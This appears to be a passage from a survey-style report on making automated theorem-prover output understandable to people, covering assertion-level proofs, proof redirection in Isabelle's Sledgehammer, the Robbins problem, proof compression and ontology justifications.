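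Huang studied the size of the steps in mathematics textbook proofs and distinguished three levels. A logic-level step applies a rule such as *modus ponens*. An assertion-level step applies a whole definition, axiom or theorem at once. A proof-level step justifies an entire section, for instance by noting that it resembles a proof the reader already knows. Proof-level steps were rare in the textbooks.

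The definition of a subset is Huang's main example. If a is in U, and U is a subset of F, then a is in F "by the definition of subset", and no textbook would elaborate. Natural deduction takes five steps:

1. Apply the definition to U and F: U is a subset of F if and only if every member of U is a member of F.
2. Keep one direction: if U is a subset of F, then every member of U is a member of F.
3. Use the fact that U is a subset of F: every member of U is a member of F.
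4. Apply this to a: if a is in U, then a is in F.
5. Use the fact that a is in U: a is in F.

People can supply these details on request, but they almost never do. Huang therefore treated the application of the definition as a single rule with its own premises and conclusion. The same definition also yields variants that work in reverse. For example, if a is in U but not in F, then U is not a subset of F. One or two tree diagrams could usually represent all the rules from one definition, so a program could search them quickly.

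Huang's program goes through a natural deduction proof from the beginning. It checks whether each line follows from earlier lines by a single definition, axiom or theorem, and if so, cites that as the reason. It then deletes every line that the conclusion no longer depends on. In the four-step proof about Ann, "Ann treats someone" follows directly from the first premise and the fact that she is a doctor, and "Ann is busy" follows from the second premise. The program can delete the two "if" lines, which leaves two steps.

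For each line, the program considers only the facts and earlier lines that the original proof of that line depends on. A wider search might find a better proof, but it would amount to proving the theorem again, with the same risk of having too many possibilities to search.

Huang tried the method on the theorem that a subgroup has the same unit element as the group containing it. The program cut a machine-generated natural deduction proof from 134 lines to 15, of which 11 were at the assertion level. Expanding those 11 back into logical rules gave a proof of 43 lines. The larger step size therefore saved only 28 lines, and the program saved the other 91 by removing detours and redundancies.

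The method usually cut the length of proofs that were already tidy by about two thirds. Proofs that worked mainly by contradiction became only about a third shorter, and most of their remaining lines were still logic-level steps. This was a serious limitation for readers of resolution proofs, which are all refutations. Huang's later paper showed that some resolution steps already correspond to the application of a definition or theorem. Under certain conditions on the starting clauses, this holds for unit resolution, in which one of the two clauses is a single statement. All three steps about Ann are of this kind. The first applies the rule about busy people and the second applies the rule about doctors, so a translator that recognises this doesn't have to break them into logical rules and reassemble them.

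### PROVERB's English

A program called PROVERB then turned the shortened proofs into English. The paper *PROVERB* describes two techniques for organising the text. Hierarchical planning divides the proof into parts and arranges them. Within each part, the program chooses what to mention next based on how the statements depend on one another and which one is currently in focus.

PROVERB's proof of the theorem about unit elements is 16 sentences long. It takes an element of the subgroup and shows that multiplying it by either unit leaves it unchanged. Both units therefore solve the same equation, which has only one solution in a group. The text reads like human writing in places, such as when it shows that one element belongs to the larger group and then introduces the next with "similarly". But it gives as much space to the fact that a group is a semigroup as to the uniqueness of solutions,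 which is the main idea of the proof and doesn't appear until sentence 15. It also uses the letter U for both the subgroup and one of its elements.

The versions of the argument about Ann compare as follows. The English version imitates PROVERB's style.

| Version | Steps | Course of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 3, after conversion to clauses | Ann treats nobody; Ann is not a doctor; contradiction |
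| Natural deduction, line by line | 7 | The same, with each premise first applied to Ann |
| Natural deduction, direct | 4 | Ann treats someone; Ann is busy; each preceded by an "if" line |
| Assertion level | 2 | Ann treats someone; Ann is busy |
| English | 2 sentences | "Since Ann is a doctor, Ann treats someone. Therefore Ann is busy." |

The refutation is shorter than either natural deduction proof because one resolution step both chooses the values of the variables and draws the inference. But most people would find the direct four-step proof easier to read, so the number of steps is a poor measure of readability.

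Huang regarded the method as only a first step. A program that removes two thirds of the lines leaves a proof a third as long, but formal proofs in AUTOMATH, an early system, were 10 to 20 times as long as the mathematicians' versions. Experts guessed that the factor might reach 5,000 to 10,000 for harder mathematics.

PROVERB also gave every reader the same level of detail. In *English Summaries of Mathematical Proofs*, Alexoudi, Zinn and Bundy (2004) objected that its text might be too advanced for novices and too elementary for experts. They also thought resolution was a poor starting point for English text, because it has only one rule, which gives a program little basis for telling kinds of steps apart. Their program, ClamNL, started from proof plans, which record larger steps such as choosing the induction variable. It could describe the same proof at several levels of detail, for example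 by citing a supporting theorem or by including its proof.

They showed the results to people who knew the underlying prover and people who did not, but said there were too few participants for the sample to be representative. Most readers found the texts easy to read and similar to textbook proofs, and thought each version contained the right amount of detail, although some would have left out more steps. These opinions can't show whether the readers understood the proofs or would have noticed a mistake.

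### Turning a refutation around

Huang's method did worst on indirect proofs, so it would help to remove the contradiction first. Blanchette (2013) gives an algorithm for this in *Redirecting Proofs by Contradiction*. He cites Donald Knuth and two co-authors, who called the unnecessary use of contradiction a sin against mathematical exposition. He then asks what a necessary use would look like, since a program can always make the proof direct.

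Refutations are confusing partly because they mix two kinds of statement. Some follow from the axioms alone and are true whenever the axioms are. Others depend on the negated goal, and Blanchette calls these tainted. The algorithm leaves the untainted steps alone and replaces each tainted step with its contrapositive. If a step infers "not Q" from "not P" and some known facts, then the same facts allow the inference from Q to P. The general form is:

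from facts a₁, …, aₘ and ¬b₁, …, ¬bₙ, infer ¬b

becomes

from facts a₁, …, aₘ and b, infer b₁ ∨ … ∨ bₙ

The algorithm then reverses the order of the new steps. Ann's refutation went from "not busy" to "treats nobody", then to "not a doctor", then to a contradiction. In reverse, the proof starts with the fact that Ann is a doctor, infers that she treats someone, and concludes that she is busy.

When a step uses two tainted statements, its contrapositive has an "or" in the conclusion, so the direct proof has to consider cases. Suppose Bo is a nurse or a doctor, and all nurses and all doctors are busy. A refutation assumes Bo is not busy, infers that Bo is not a nurse and not a doctor, and reaches a contradiction. The direct proof starts from "Bo is a nurse or a doctor" and shows in each case that Bo is busy.

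Completing every case separately could make the proof much longer. In one of Blanchette's examples, a seven-step refutation would become a nine-step direct proof, because both cases end with the same two steps. An earlier prototype sometimes produced proofs that grew exponentially. The new algorithm puts into each case only the steps unique to that case, and rejoins the cases as soon as they would overlap. It produces exactly one direct step for each step of the refutation, plus one to justify each division into cases. Blanchette writes that the algorithm can easily process proofs with thousands of steps.

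A proof about lists shows how much this helps. The tail of a list is what remains when we remove its first element, and the theorem is that the tail is never longer than the list. The prover Vampire assumed that the tail was longer and, after five steps, had derived that the tail of the empty list is not empty and reached a contradiction. The direct version also has five steps:

1. The tail of the empty list is empty.
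2. There is a list u that changes nothing when we append it to the original list, and whose tail is empty.
3. If we drop as many elements from the original list as it contains, the tail of what remains is empty.
4. If we drop that many elements from the tail instead, nothing remains.
5. The tail is therefore no longer than the list.

Every statement is now true, and the theorem comes at the end. The algorithm reverses the prover's argument but can't replace it with a better one. Blanchette finds the reversed proof easier to understand but not quite like a human proof, since a person would probably not think of dropping elements.

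### Readable proofs in Isabelle

Blanchette wrote the algorithm for Sledgehammer, a tool in the proof assistant Isabelle. When a user wants to prove a statement, Sledgehammer selects hundreds of possibly useful facts from Isabelle's libraries, translates them and sends them to several automated provers. If a prover finds a proof, Isabelle must rebuild it from its own primitive rules to guard against bugs.

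One line of text that names the relevant lemmas and calls metis, a small resolution prover inside Isabelle, is usually enough to find the proof again. The line shows a reader which facts matter but not how the proof combines them. Smolka and Blanchette (2013), in *Robust, Semi-Intelligible Isabelle Proofs from ATP Proofs*, list other drawbacks. Metis has to repeat the search whenever Isabelle processes the file, small changes elsewhere can make it fail, and some proofs are too hard for it to find.

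Sledgehammer's designers originally planned to produce full proofs in Isar, Isabelle's language for readable proofs. Lawrence Paulson and Kong Woei Susanto built a prototype that translated every inference separately. For one simple statement about the union of two sets, it printed six assumptions and seven steps ending in a contradiction, although a single line could prove it in milliseconds. Many of the generated proofs contained syntax errors, and users disliked putting even the correct ones in their files.

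*Semi-intelligible Isar Proofs from Machine-Generated Proofs* (Blanchette, Böhme and colleagues, 2015) describes the later version, which builds a proof in stages. Its example is a switch that is either On or Off and a function, flip, that changes one state into the other. The theorem is that flip never returns the state it was given.

| Stage | Steps | What Sledgehammer does |
|---|---|---|
| Vampire's refutation | 20 | Reads the prover's output |
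| Refutation in Isabelle | 5 | Merges trivial steps and cites known facts by name |
| Direct proof | 5 | Turns the refutation around |
| Finished proof | 2 | Compresses the direct proof |

Twelve of Vampire's 20 steps only negate the goal and rewrite formulas, so Sledgehammer can drop them without losing any of the argument. The finished proof first shows that flipping Off does not give Off, then that flipping any state x does not give x. A person would probably have treated On and Off as separate cases, but the generated proof handles On inside the last step, where the reader can't see it.

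When a prover creates a Skolem function, Sledgehammer introduces it with an "obtain" step. For Ann's problem, this step could introduce a function f such that every doctor x treats f(x). The reader learns where f comes from but still has to work out what it stands for.

Even printing a formula can be difficult, because Isabelle may not be able to parse its own output without type labels. If Sledgehammer labelled every expression, the equation "xs = ys" between two lists of whole numbers would carry five labels, so it looks for a small set from which Isabelle can work out the rest.

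Before showing the proof to the user, Sledgehammer runs each step and records how long it takes. It can replace metis with another method, such as one for arithmetic, if that works better. It also removes facts that a step doesn't need. Then it tries to merge pairs of steps in which only the second uses the first's result, and it keeps the merged step if that takes at most 50 per cent longer than the original two together. It starts with the longest formulas, since these clutter the text most. One 54-step proof came from work on the Robbins problem, an algebra question whose equational proof was notoriously hard to understand. Merging shortened it to 29 steps and made it run nearly half a second faster in Isabelle.

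The limit on merging depends on Isabelle's speed, not on how easily a reader can follow the proof. Blanchette and colleagues say that speed can be measured precisely, while intelligibility is subjective. A fully compressed proof is one line long and can be very cryptic, so users who want more detail can limit the compression.

*Escape to Mizar from ATPs* (Alama 2012) reports the same difficulty in translating proofs from the prover E into Mizar, another language for legible proofs. Mizar accepts a step if it is "obvious" in a technical sense, roughly that it applies at most one general premise to one particular case. Many of E's steps were so small that Mizar could combine several into one, but others were too large for Mizar to accept, and one simple resolution step became a short proof. When Alama compressed a proof as far as Mizar allowed, the result could be as "inhuman" as the original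 refutation.

### Testing Sledgehammer on 2,461 goals

Blanchette and colleagues tested the new version on 2,461 statements from existing Isabelle files. Half came from a collection called Judgment Day, which they considered representative of Isabelle's uses, and the rest concerned arithmetic or the theory of resolution. Each of seven provers had 30 seconds per statement, and together they found 7,893 proofs, often several for the same statement.

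| Outcome | Proofs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Isabelle rebuilt the proof from one line | 7,734 | 98.0% |
| Isabelle rebuilt it only with a structured Isar proof | 104 | 1.3% |
| Isabelle could not rebuild it | 55 | 0.7% |

The structured proofs succeeded in about two thirds of the cases where a one-line proof had failed. Just over half of the 104 came from Z3 and veriT, which are not resolution provers and have built-in methods for arithmetic. Metis has no such methods, so it often can't reproduce their proofs in one line.

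These figures are good evidence that Isabelle can check the generated proofs, but the test had no human readers, so it doesn't show whether people can read them. The effect of compression on length is also unclear, since the paper reports it for individual examples and not as an average.

Some users turned on the feature to understand a proof. One wrote that "reading a proof that nobody wrote [is] a very nice sensation". Others put generated proofs into the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection, usually because metis had failed.

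### What is still hard to read

Blanchette and colleagues chose to print both good and bad examples. In a proof about computing roots, every step is a plain equation or inequality, and they call it fairly readable for a machine-generated proof. They admit that another, from a network security project, is hard to read. It splits into two cases, depending on whether a long condition holds, and reaches the same long conclusion in both. A later version of Sledgehammer proved the statement in one line.

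Invented functions can make even short proofs hard to follow. One four-step proof contains a function that Sledgehammer named mm. Given two sets, mm picks an element of the first that is not in the second, if there is one. Until the reader realises this, the argument is hard to connect with the theorem. A mathematician would have written "take an element of the first set that is not in the second" and named that element. The generated proof instead defines mm for every pair of sets at once and never describes it in words.

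Other steps are valid but seem pointless to a human reader. One proof about lists includes the statement that either n − n is less than the length of a certain non-empty list, or n is less than n. The first half just means that zero is less than the length of a non-empty list, and the second half is always false. The prover presumably derived the statement by combining general facts about numbers, and no later stage detects that it is odd.

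This is why the authors call their proofs only "semi-intelligible". Sledgehammer can reverse an argument, merge its steps and tidy its notation, but the underlying argument is still the one the prover found. The steps may still jump between separate lines of reasoning, although users prefer a single chain. The authors hoped that later programs would rearrange such proofs and discover useful concepts and lemmas, which matter more as proofs get longer. Lingenfelder had looked for lemmas in the refutation graph 25 years earlier, and other researchers had built two systems, TRAMP and Otterfier, that produced assertion-level proofs. Blanchette wanted to try both, but they were large and unmaintained, and he found them almost impossible to install on a modern computer.

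Sledgehammer's users can sometimes get a better proof by running it again, because different provers find very different proofs and the same prover may find a different one on another day. For example, Blanchette copied the proof with the statement about n − n into his own work unchanged, and a month later Sledgehammer found a much simpler one that fit into a single call to metis.

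## The Robbins problem: a short machine proof that was hard to understand

The computer proof that settled the Robbins problem in 1996, after about sixty years, runs forwards through a small number of equations, and a patient person can check each one by hand. Many resolution proofs are hard to read because they run backwards or mention functions that the prover invented, but this one does neither. Yet the mathematicians who studied it learned very little about why the answer is yes.

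### The question

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two operations are enough to express it: x + y for "x or y", and n(x) for "not x". In 1933 E. V. Huntington showed that all its laws follow from three equations:

- x + y = y + x
- (x + y) + z = x + (y + z)
- n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

The third, Huntington's equation, is the familiar fact that "x and not y, or x and y" amounts to x. Shortly afterwards his student Herbert Robbins conjectured that an equation with one fewer negation could replace it:

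n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

This means that "x or y, and x or not y" is also just x. A Robbins algebra is any structure that obeys the first two laws and Robbins's equation. Every Boolean algebra is one, and the question was whether every Robbins algebra is Boolean. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*, neither Robbins nor Huntington could find a proof or a counterexample, and the logician Alfred Tarski gave the problem to many of his students and colleagues.

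The translations into "and" and "or" make the problem look easier than it is, because they rely on "not not x" being x, which isn't an axiom of a Robbins algebra. With that assumption, the proof takes two lines. Negating both sides of Robbins's equation and cancelling the double negation gives n(x + y) + n(x + n(y)) = n(x). Replacing x with n(x) and cancelling again gives Huntington's equation.

People did an important part of the work before the final search. McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, recounts that Steve Winker learned of the problem in 1979 and began looking for extra conditions that would make a Robbins algebra Boolean. Winker proved by hand, with insight from computer searches, that either of two very weak conditions is enough:

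- There are elements C and D such that C + D = C.
- There are elements C and D such that n(C + D) = n(C).

After that, nobody had to derive Huntington's equation directly. It was enough to find one suitable pair of elements in every Robbins algebra.

### What EQP found

William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory wrote EQP, a theorem prover that works only with equations and derives new ones by substituting one into another. EQP treats sums that differ only in order or grouping as the same expression, so its proofs contain no steps that merely rearrange a sum. But two expressions can then match in a huge number of ways. EQP therefore kept only the simplest matches, at the risk of discarding every route to a proof. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article, this restriction sometimes reduced the number of inferences from a pair of equations from millions to tens.

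McCune ran fourteen searches of several days each, about five weeks of computer time in total. The successful search ran for about eight days, used about 30 megabytes of memory, and established Winker's second condition on 10 October 1996.

The proof starts by applying Robbins's equation to itself. With the variables renamed and the sums reordered, the equation is:

n(n(n(x) + y) + n(x + y)) = y

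Put n(x) + y in place of x, and n(x + y) in place of y. The new equation contains the whole left side of the old one, which equals y. Replacing that part with y gives:

n(n(n(x + y) + n(x) + y) + y) = n(x + y)

Three more substitutions of the same kind lead to the following equation, in which 2y means y + y:

n(n(n(n(n(x) + y) + x + 2y) + n(n(x) + y) + z) + n(y + z)) = z

A reader can check this equation by matching brackets, but can't tell from it what to do next. Translating it into ordinary Boolean algebra doesn't help, because the left side simplifies to z and the equation becomes z = z. Every equation in the proof is similarly obvious to somebody who already has all the Boolean laws, so its meaning doesn't explain why EQP's proof depends on it.

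The end of the proof is easier to interpret. For the published version, which McCune, in *Solution of the Robbins Problem*, outlines, EQP reached Winker's first condition instead of the second, through the equation

n(n(3x) + x) + 2x = 2x

Here C is 2x and D is n(n(3x) + x). In a Boolean algebra 3x equals x, so D means "not (not x or x)", which is always false. D is therefore zero, and the equation means that adding zero changes nothing. This explains why the equation is useful, but not why D needed three copies of x or how anyone might have thought of D.

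EQP could not write its proof in a form that a proof checker could process, so McCune used the proof to guide Otter, an older prover that spelled out every rearrangement of a sum. A very simple program then checked Otter's version. Other people checked the proof by hand and with independent programs. But the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article, which is based on one by McCune, reports that careful study of EQP's proofs had yielded "little insight into the nature of the problem". All the proofs known in 2000 were still based on EQP's. The four-colour proof had been too long to survey, but EQP's was short, so length can't explain why it was hard to understand.

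### Rewriting the proof for people

Kauffman (2001), in *The Robbins problem*, argued that people could fill in and understand the computer's proof if they changed the notation. Kauffman held that a change of notation can matter as much as a change of language, and that a suitable one could give people access to an area of mathematics that only computers had been able to reach. For example, if square brackets mean "not" and expressions side by side mean "or", Robbins's equation becomes [[x y] [x [y]]] = x, with no plus signs and no letter n. Readers no longer need to attend to order and grouping, and they can see the nesting at a glance.

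Bernd Dahn took another approach and simplified the proof with ILF, a system for restructuring and presenting computer proofs. Vyskočil, Stanovský and Urban, in *Automated Proof Compression by Invention of New Definitions*, describe this simplification as semi-automatic, so a person still had to make some of the choices. Grabowski (2001), in *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras*, combined Dahn's results with those of McCune and Huntington in a formal Mizar proof.

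One of the simplest ways to restructure such a proof is to name a subterm that keeps returning. The expression n(n(x) + y) appears throughout the equations above. If δ(x, y) stands for it, they become much shorter:

| Equation | With δ |
|---|---|
| n(n(n(x) + y) + n(x + y)) = y | δ(x + y, δ(x, y)) = y |
| n(n(n(n(x) + y) + x + y) + y) = n(n(x) + y) | δ(δ(x, y) + x + y, y) = δ(x, y) |
| n(n(n(n(x) + y) + x + 2y) + n(n(x) + y)) = y | δ(δ(x, y) + x + 2y, δ(x, y)) = y |
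| n(n(3x) + x) + 2x = 2x | δ(3x, x) + 2x = 2x |

In the short notation, the third row looks like a variation on the first, which was hard to see before. In both, δ removes everything except y. The last row shows that the disguised zero is a value of δ. But the notation still doesn't show why anyone would try δ(3x, x).

Lemmas can also help, because they give the reader places to stop. In Winker's chain of results, each lemma uses the one before, and EQP's discovery completes the chain. *Robbins Algebra* (Veroff, 2002) replaces the usual sequence of proofs with a single derivation of Huntington's equation. This is tidier for a proof checker, but a human reader loses Winker's intermediate goals, which were the most meaningful part of the argument.

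Kauffman's optimism and McCune's verdict are compatible if they concern different things. Better notation can help a reader follow every step, but the reader may still not understand why a weaker-looking equation should be enough.

### Searching for a shorter proof

A prover stops at the first proof it finds. Kinyon (2018), in *Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving*, writes that in his experience this proof is never simple, and describes a way to improve it by running the prover again. A prover such as Prover9 keeps a waiting list of statements, repeatedly picks one, combines it with those it has already picked, and adds the results to the list. Kinyon gives Prover9 the steps of the first proof as hints, so that it picks matching statements early. With the search order changed, Prover9 usually finds a different proof, which Kinyon can then use as the next set of hints.

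Kinyon also lowers the maximum number of symbols allowed in a statement, so the prover has to find a proof without the longest formulas. His example is a theorem about loops, which are like groups except that multiplication need not be associative.

| Run | Symbol limit set by Kinyon | Steps | Longest chain of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proof | None | 470 | 43 |
| With hints | None | 265 | 42 |
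| With new hints | None | 236 | 39 |
| Limit introduced | 48 | 192 | 33 |
| Lower limit | 40 | 216 | 35 |
| Lower still | 30 | 183 | 30 |
| Best proof, after many runs | 24 | 150 | 29 |

The first proof contained a statement of 87 symbols, so the best one is simpler in several ways. But a proof can improve on some measures and get worse on others. Between the runs with limits of 40 and 30, Kinyon found a proof with 195 steps, compared with 192 in the earlier one, but its formulas were much shorter and so was its longest chain. He asks whether that proof is simpler but doesn't answer. Even 150 steps is long for a person to read, and Kinyon doesn't claim that the proof of that length reveals the idea behind the theorem.

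A more recent challenge allows a comparison between a short proof and a clear one. In a project on equations with a single operation, written ◇, the prover Vampire took 62 steps to show that

x = x ◇ (y ◇ ((z ◇ x) ◇ y))

implies

x = x ◇ (y ◇ (z ◇ (x ◇ z)))

The mathematician Terence Tao asked for another proof, by any means, because nobody could make sense of Vampire's. In response, Kondylidou, Blanchette and Heule (2026) wrote a program called Krympa, described in *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)*. Krympa turns Vampire's refutation into a direct proof and treats each intermediate result as a separate problem. Vampire and another prover, Twee, try to prove each result from the axiom alone, from the axiom and earlier results, and in a more general form. Krympa then combines the shortest pieces into a 20-step proof.

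Across 117 other theorems from the project, each with an original proof of at least 15 steps, the program's best settings reduced the average proof length from 26.3 steps to 11.4. The largest reduction was from 151 steps to 10. Kondylidou and colleagues call the shorter proofs "arguably easier to understand", but they don't report testing this with readers.

Kinyon also answered Tao's challenge, with a 24-step proof of a stronger statement, x = x ◇ y. So the first equation forces ◇ to return whatever is on its left, whatever is on its right, and the second equation is one instance of this. Krympa's proof is four steps shorter, but Kinyon's result is far easier to remember and use. Krympa's proof includes several special cases of x = x ◇ y but never the general equation.

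### Compression by inventing definitions

The abbreviation δ came from noticing a repeated expression, and a program can look for such repetitions too. Vyskočil and his co-authors measure the weight of a proof by counting its symbols. Their program looks for the definition that most reduces the total weight, counting the definition itself. It applies that definition wherever it can, then looks for another, and stops when no new definition would reduce the weight further.

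Suppose a proof contains only the term f(f(…f(a)…)), with 100 copies of f. Its weight is 101. A definition d(X) that stands for ten applications of f weighs 14, and the term rewritten with ten copies of d weighs 11, for a total of 25. A definition covering two applications would save less because the term would still need 50 copies of d, and one covering fifty would save less because the definition itself would be long.

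Replacing terms in this way can break the link between one line and the next. If d stands for "a or b", resolution can no longer infer "b" directly from the lines "d" and "not a". The reader has to unfold d, make the inference and fold the result again. Vyskočil and colleagues call this a macro-inference and compare it with how proof assistants apply definitions without mentioning them.

They tested the program on about 8,000 automatically found proofs, but a lower symbol count doesn't make a definition worth learning. *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms* (2025) repeats their observation that mathematicians rarely find the mechanically produced definitions interesting, and that learning each one takes effort. Learning an abbreviation used only once or twice may take a reader more effort than it saves. Mechanically produced definitions can still be useful to a prover.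 The program in *Twitch* (2026) finds the abbreviations that compress an easier proof most, then steers the search for a harder proof towards the same patterns.

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) measures how much repetition authors remove by stating lemmas. It compares each proof with a version that writes out every lemma in full wherever the proof uses it. By this measure, mathlib, the main library of the proof assistant Lean, achieves 73 per cent of the compression available in its proofs, and human research code achieves 61 per cent. AI-written proofs have two to four times as much compression available as mathlib's. But because the measure detects only repetition, it does not count the benefit of a lemma that a proof uses once, even if that lemma contains the main idea.

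Comparing several proofs can reveal more than compressing one. In *Commutativity theorems for groups and semigroups* (2017), mathematicians wanted to prove a theorem for every exponent p, but Prover9 has no built-in description of the whole numbers, so it could handle only one value at a time. They noticed that its proofs for several values had many similar steps. This led them to a lemma containing the essential idea, which would have been hard to find in any one proof, and then to a more general theorem.

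### Wolfram's single axiom

Boolean algebra also has axiom systems with only one equation. In January 2025 Wolfram, in *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, returned to one that he says he found on 29 January 2000:

((a · b) · c) · (a · ((a · c) · a)) = c

The dot stands for "not both". The equation is easy to check for this operation by letting c be true and then false. Wolfram's software needs 307 steps to derive the rest of Boolean algebra from it, and some of the intermediate lemmas have 60 symbols. Wolfram printed a version of the proof in a book in 2002, in 4-point type to fit it on two pages, and writes that nobody has made much progress in understanding it since.

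He concentrates on the part that proves a · b = b · a, which takes 104 steps. Written out without lemmas, it requires 83,314 applications of the axiom, and the expressions grow to a size of 63,245 before shrinking again. He then tries several of the remedies that people had applied to other proofs:

- **Notation:** Wolfram lists the most common subexpressions and concludes that naming them would neither compress the proof much nor make it easier to understand.
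- **Popular lemmas:** Proofs of 1,341 small theorems use about 1,200 different lemmas, and 49 of these appear in every proof. They are mostly long formulas from the early steps, not recognisable landmarks. If the software may assume all 49, the proof of a · b = b · a needs only 51 lemmas, but Wolfram finds it no clearer.
- **Extra axioms:** Two added lemmas shorten the proof of another theorem from 56 steps to 9. Even those nine steps are "remarkably hard to follow".
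- **Language models:** The models he tried either produced false proofs or described the real one in general terms. These were the models of early 2025 or before, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

Wolfram doubts that anyone will make the proof understandable. He attributes the difficulty to computational irreducibility, his term for processes whose outcome nobody can predict with less work than carrying them out. The theorem may be true without any explanation beyond the steps of the proof.

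His experiments don't establish this. Few possible theorems have short proofs, but this one still might. Wolfram also shows that his software misses shorter proofs. When he gave it 5,062 lemmas he knew could be proved in two steps, it most often took four, and in one case fifteen. The 104-step proof may therefore be far from the shortest. Kinyon's answer to Tao also shows that a stronger theorem can explain a result when shortening the original proof does not. Studying the lemmas of one proof can't rule out a similar discovery here.

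In *A single axiom for Boolean algebra* (Burris, Roberts and Le Floch, 2025), the only dispute about Wolfram's essay concerns credit. Le Floch points out that Wolfram had sent McCune and Robert Veroff a list of 25 candidate axioms. In June 2000 they proved that one of these, different from the axiom in Wolfram's essay, was sufficient, and in 2002 they and four others published a proof for the essay's axiom. Le Floch thinks there is a good chance that Wolfram found both first, but had no reproducible account from him of how he eliminated the other candidates.

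## Ontology reasoners: measuring which justifications people can follow

The standard explanation in ontology software has no steps, unlike Wolfram's proof, which has far too many for a reader. An ontology is a formal vocabulary for a subject, with axioms that state how its terms relate, such as "every cell is a compound". A program called a reasoner works out what else follows from the axioms, and the result is sometimes absurd. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) uses medical axioms which imply that amputating a finger is also amputating the whole hand. Whoever maintains such an ontology has to find out which axioms led to that conclusion.

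### A conclusion without steps

In Protégé, a popular ontology editor, users can click a question mark next to a conclusion to ask where it came from. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual answer, a list of minimal axiom sets. Each set implies the conclusion, but would not if any one axiom were removed. Ontology researchers call such a set a "justification", although it contains only the premises, not the reasoning.

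A minimal set can contain just a handful of axioms from a very large ontology, and reading them is often enough to spot a mistake. But one conclusion may have a great many minimal sets. Suppose a chain of ten links connects two terms, and either of two axioms is enough to establish each link. A minimal set needs one axiom per link, so these 20 axioms yield 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sets.

Even a single small set can be baffling. Here is a version of an example from Matthew Horridge and colleagues, who studied what makes minimal sets hard to understand:

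1. No person is a film.
2. Everything R-rated is a categorised film.
3. Every categorised film is a film.
4. A thing is R-rated exactly when it has a thriller script or all its violence levels are high.
5. Anything that has a violence level is a film.

These axioms imply that no person can exist. Something with no violence level counts, in logic, as a thing whose violence levels are all high, because it has none that is not high. It is therefore R-rated by axiom 4, and a film by axioms 2 and 3. Anything that does have a violence level is a film by axiom 5. Everything is therefore a film, and since no person is a film, there are no people.

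Readers need the step "everything is a film", which is not among the five axioms. It is hard to find because "all its violence levels are high" suggests in ordinary English that there is at least one. *In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, gives this misreading of "only" and "all" as an example of how axioms can behave differently than users expect.

All five axioms are necessary. Without axiom 5, for instance, a person could have a low violence level without being a film. But the thriller script in axiom 4 isn't used in the argument, so a minimal set can still contain irrelevant material.

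Borgwardt and colleagues give another set of five axioms, with the proof steps. Every cell is a compound, and no atom is a compound. Every cell culture is a material object, and every material object contains at least one atom. A cell culture also contains at least one cell, and it contains only cells. These axioms imply that there are no cell cultures. The proof first derives that every cell culture contains an atom, which is reasonable, and then that this atom is also a cell, because a culture contains only cells. A reader can see that this second step is wrong and that the error probably comes from the word "only".

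### Choosing which proof to show

Software that displays steps has to choose among many possible proofs. *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general way to compare them. Description logics are the restricted logics in which people write ontologies. The reasoner supplies a network of possible steps, each leading from a group of premises to one conclusion. A proof is a selection from this network that starts with axioms, ends with the statement to be explained, and contains no cycles.

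*Finding Good Proofs for Description Logic Entailments Using Recursive Quality Measures* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2021) compares several measures of proof quality, where lower is better. The third column below shows three of them for the doubling sequence from the start of this report, in which each number up to *x*₂₀ is the previous one added to itself.

| Measure | What it counts | Value for *x*₂₀ | Finding the best proof |
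|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Statements, each counted once | 21 | NP-complete |
| Tree size | Statements, counted again each time the proof uses them | 2,097,151 | Polynomial time |
| Depth | Steps in the longest chain from an axiom to the conclusion | 20 | Polynomial time |

Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, which usually makes a problem manageable. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for solving NP-complete problems on every input. The problem here is to decide whether a proof exists with at most a given number of statements.

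The smallest number, 21, belongs to size, which is the hardest measure to minimise because different parts of a proof can share a lemma. Suppose the conclusion needs both P and Q, and each can be proved separately with four statements. Each also follows in one step from a lemma that takes five statements to establish. For P alone, the separate route is shorter, with four statements against six, and the same is true of Q. Choosing the shorter route each time gives a proof of nine statements, including the conclusion. But using the lemma for both gives a proof of only eight, because the lemma is proved once. To minimise size, a program therefore can't settle one part of the proof without considering the others.

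Tree size counts a lemma twice if the proof uses it twice, so combining the smallest proofs of each part always gives the smallest proof overall. An axiom has a tree size of 1, and any other statement has a tree size of 1 plus the tree sizes of its premises. Depth works similarly, with 0 for an axiom and 1 plus the largest depth among the premises for any other statement. A program can minimise either measure with a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, which route planners use to find the shortest path. It starts from the axioms, repeatedly picks the statement with the smallest or shallowest proof so far, and checks which new statements it can now derive.

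These results apply when the number of possible steps grows polynomially with the size of the ontology, as it does for ELK, a fast reasoner for a simple description logic. In richer logics the number can grow exponentially, and minimising each of the three measures can then be NP-hard.

The difference between size and tree size mattered less in practice. Alrabbaa and colleagues (2020) extracted 1,573 distinct reasoning tasks from existing ontologies and searched for the best proof by both measures. In every case, the smallest tree was the smallest proof written out with its repetitions. A program could therefore have used the easier measure and found the same proof, at least on these ontologies.

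### When a smaller proof has harder steps

A small proof is not necessarily easy to understand, since a minimal axiom set and its conclusion already form a one-step proof. Alrabbaa and colleagues also built proofs in which each step eliminates a term, until only the conclusion's terms are left. For the cell cultures, such a proof could eliminate "compound" by deriving that no cell is an atom, and "material object" by deriving that every cell culture contains an atom. Like assertion-level steps, these steps can each cover several small logical inferences.

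Most of these elimination proofs were about as small as ELK's or smaller. But ELK uses a short list of fixed rules that a reader can learn, while those made with one tool, LETHE, contained 362 different patterns of inference, so understanding one step may do little to help a reader follow the next.

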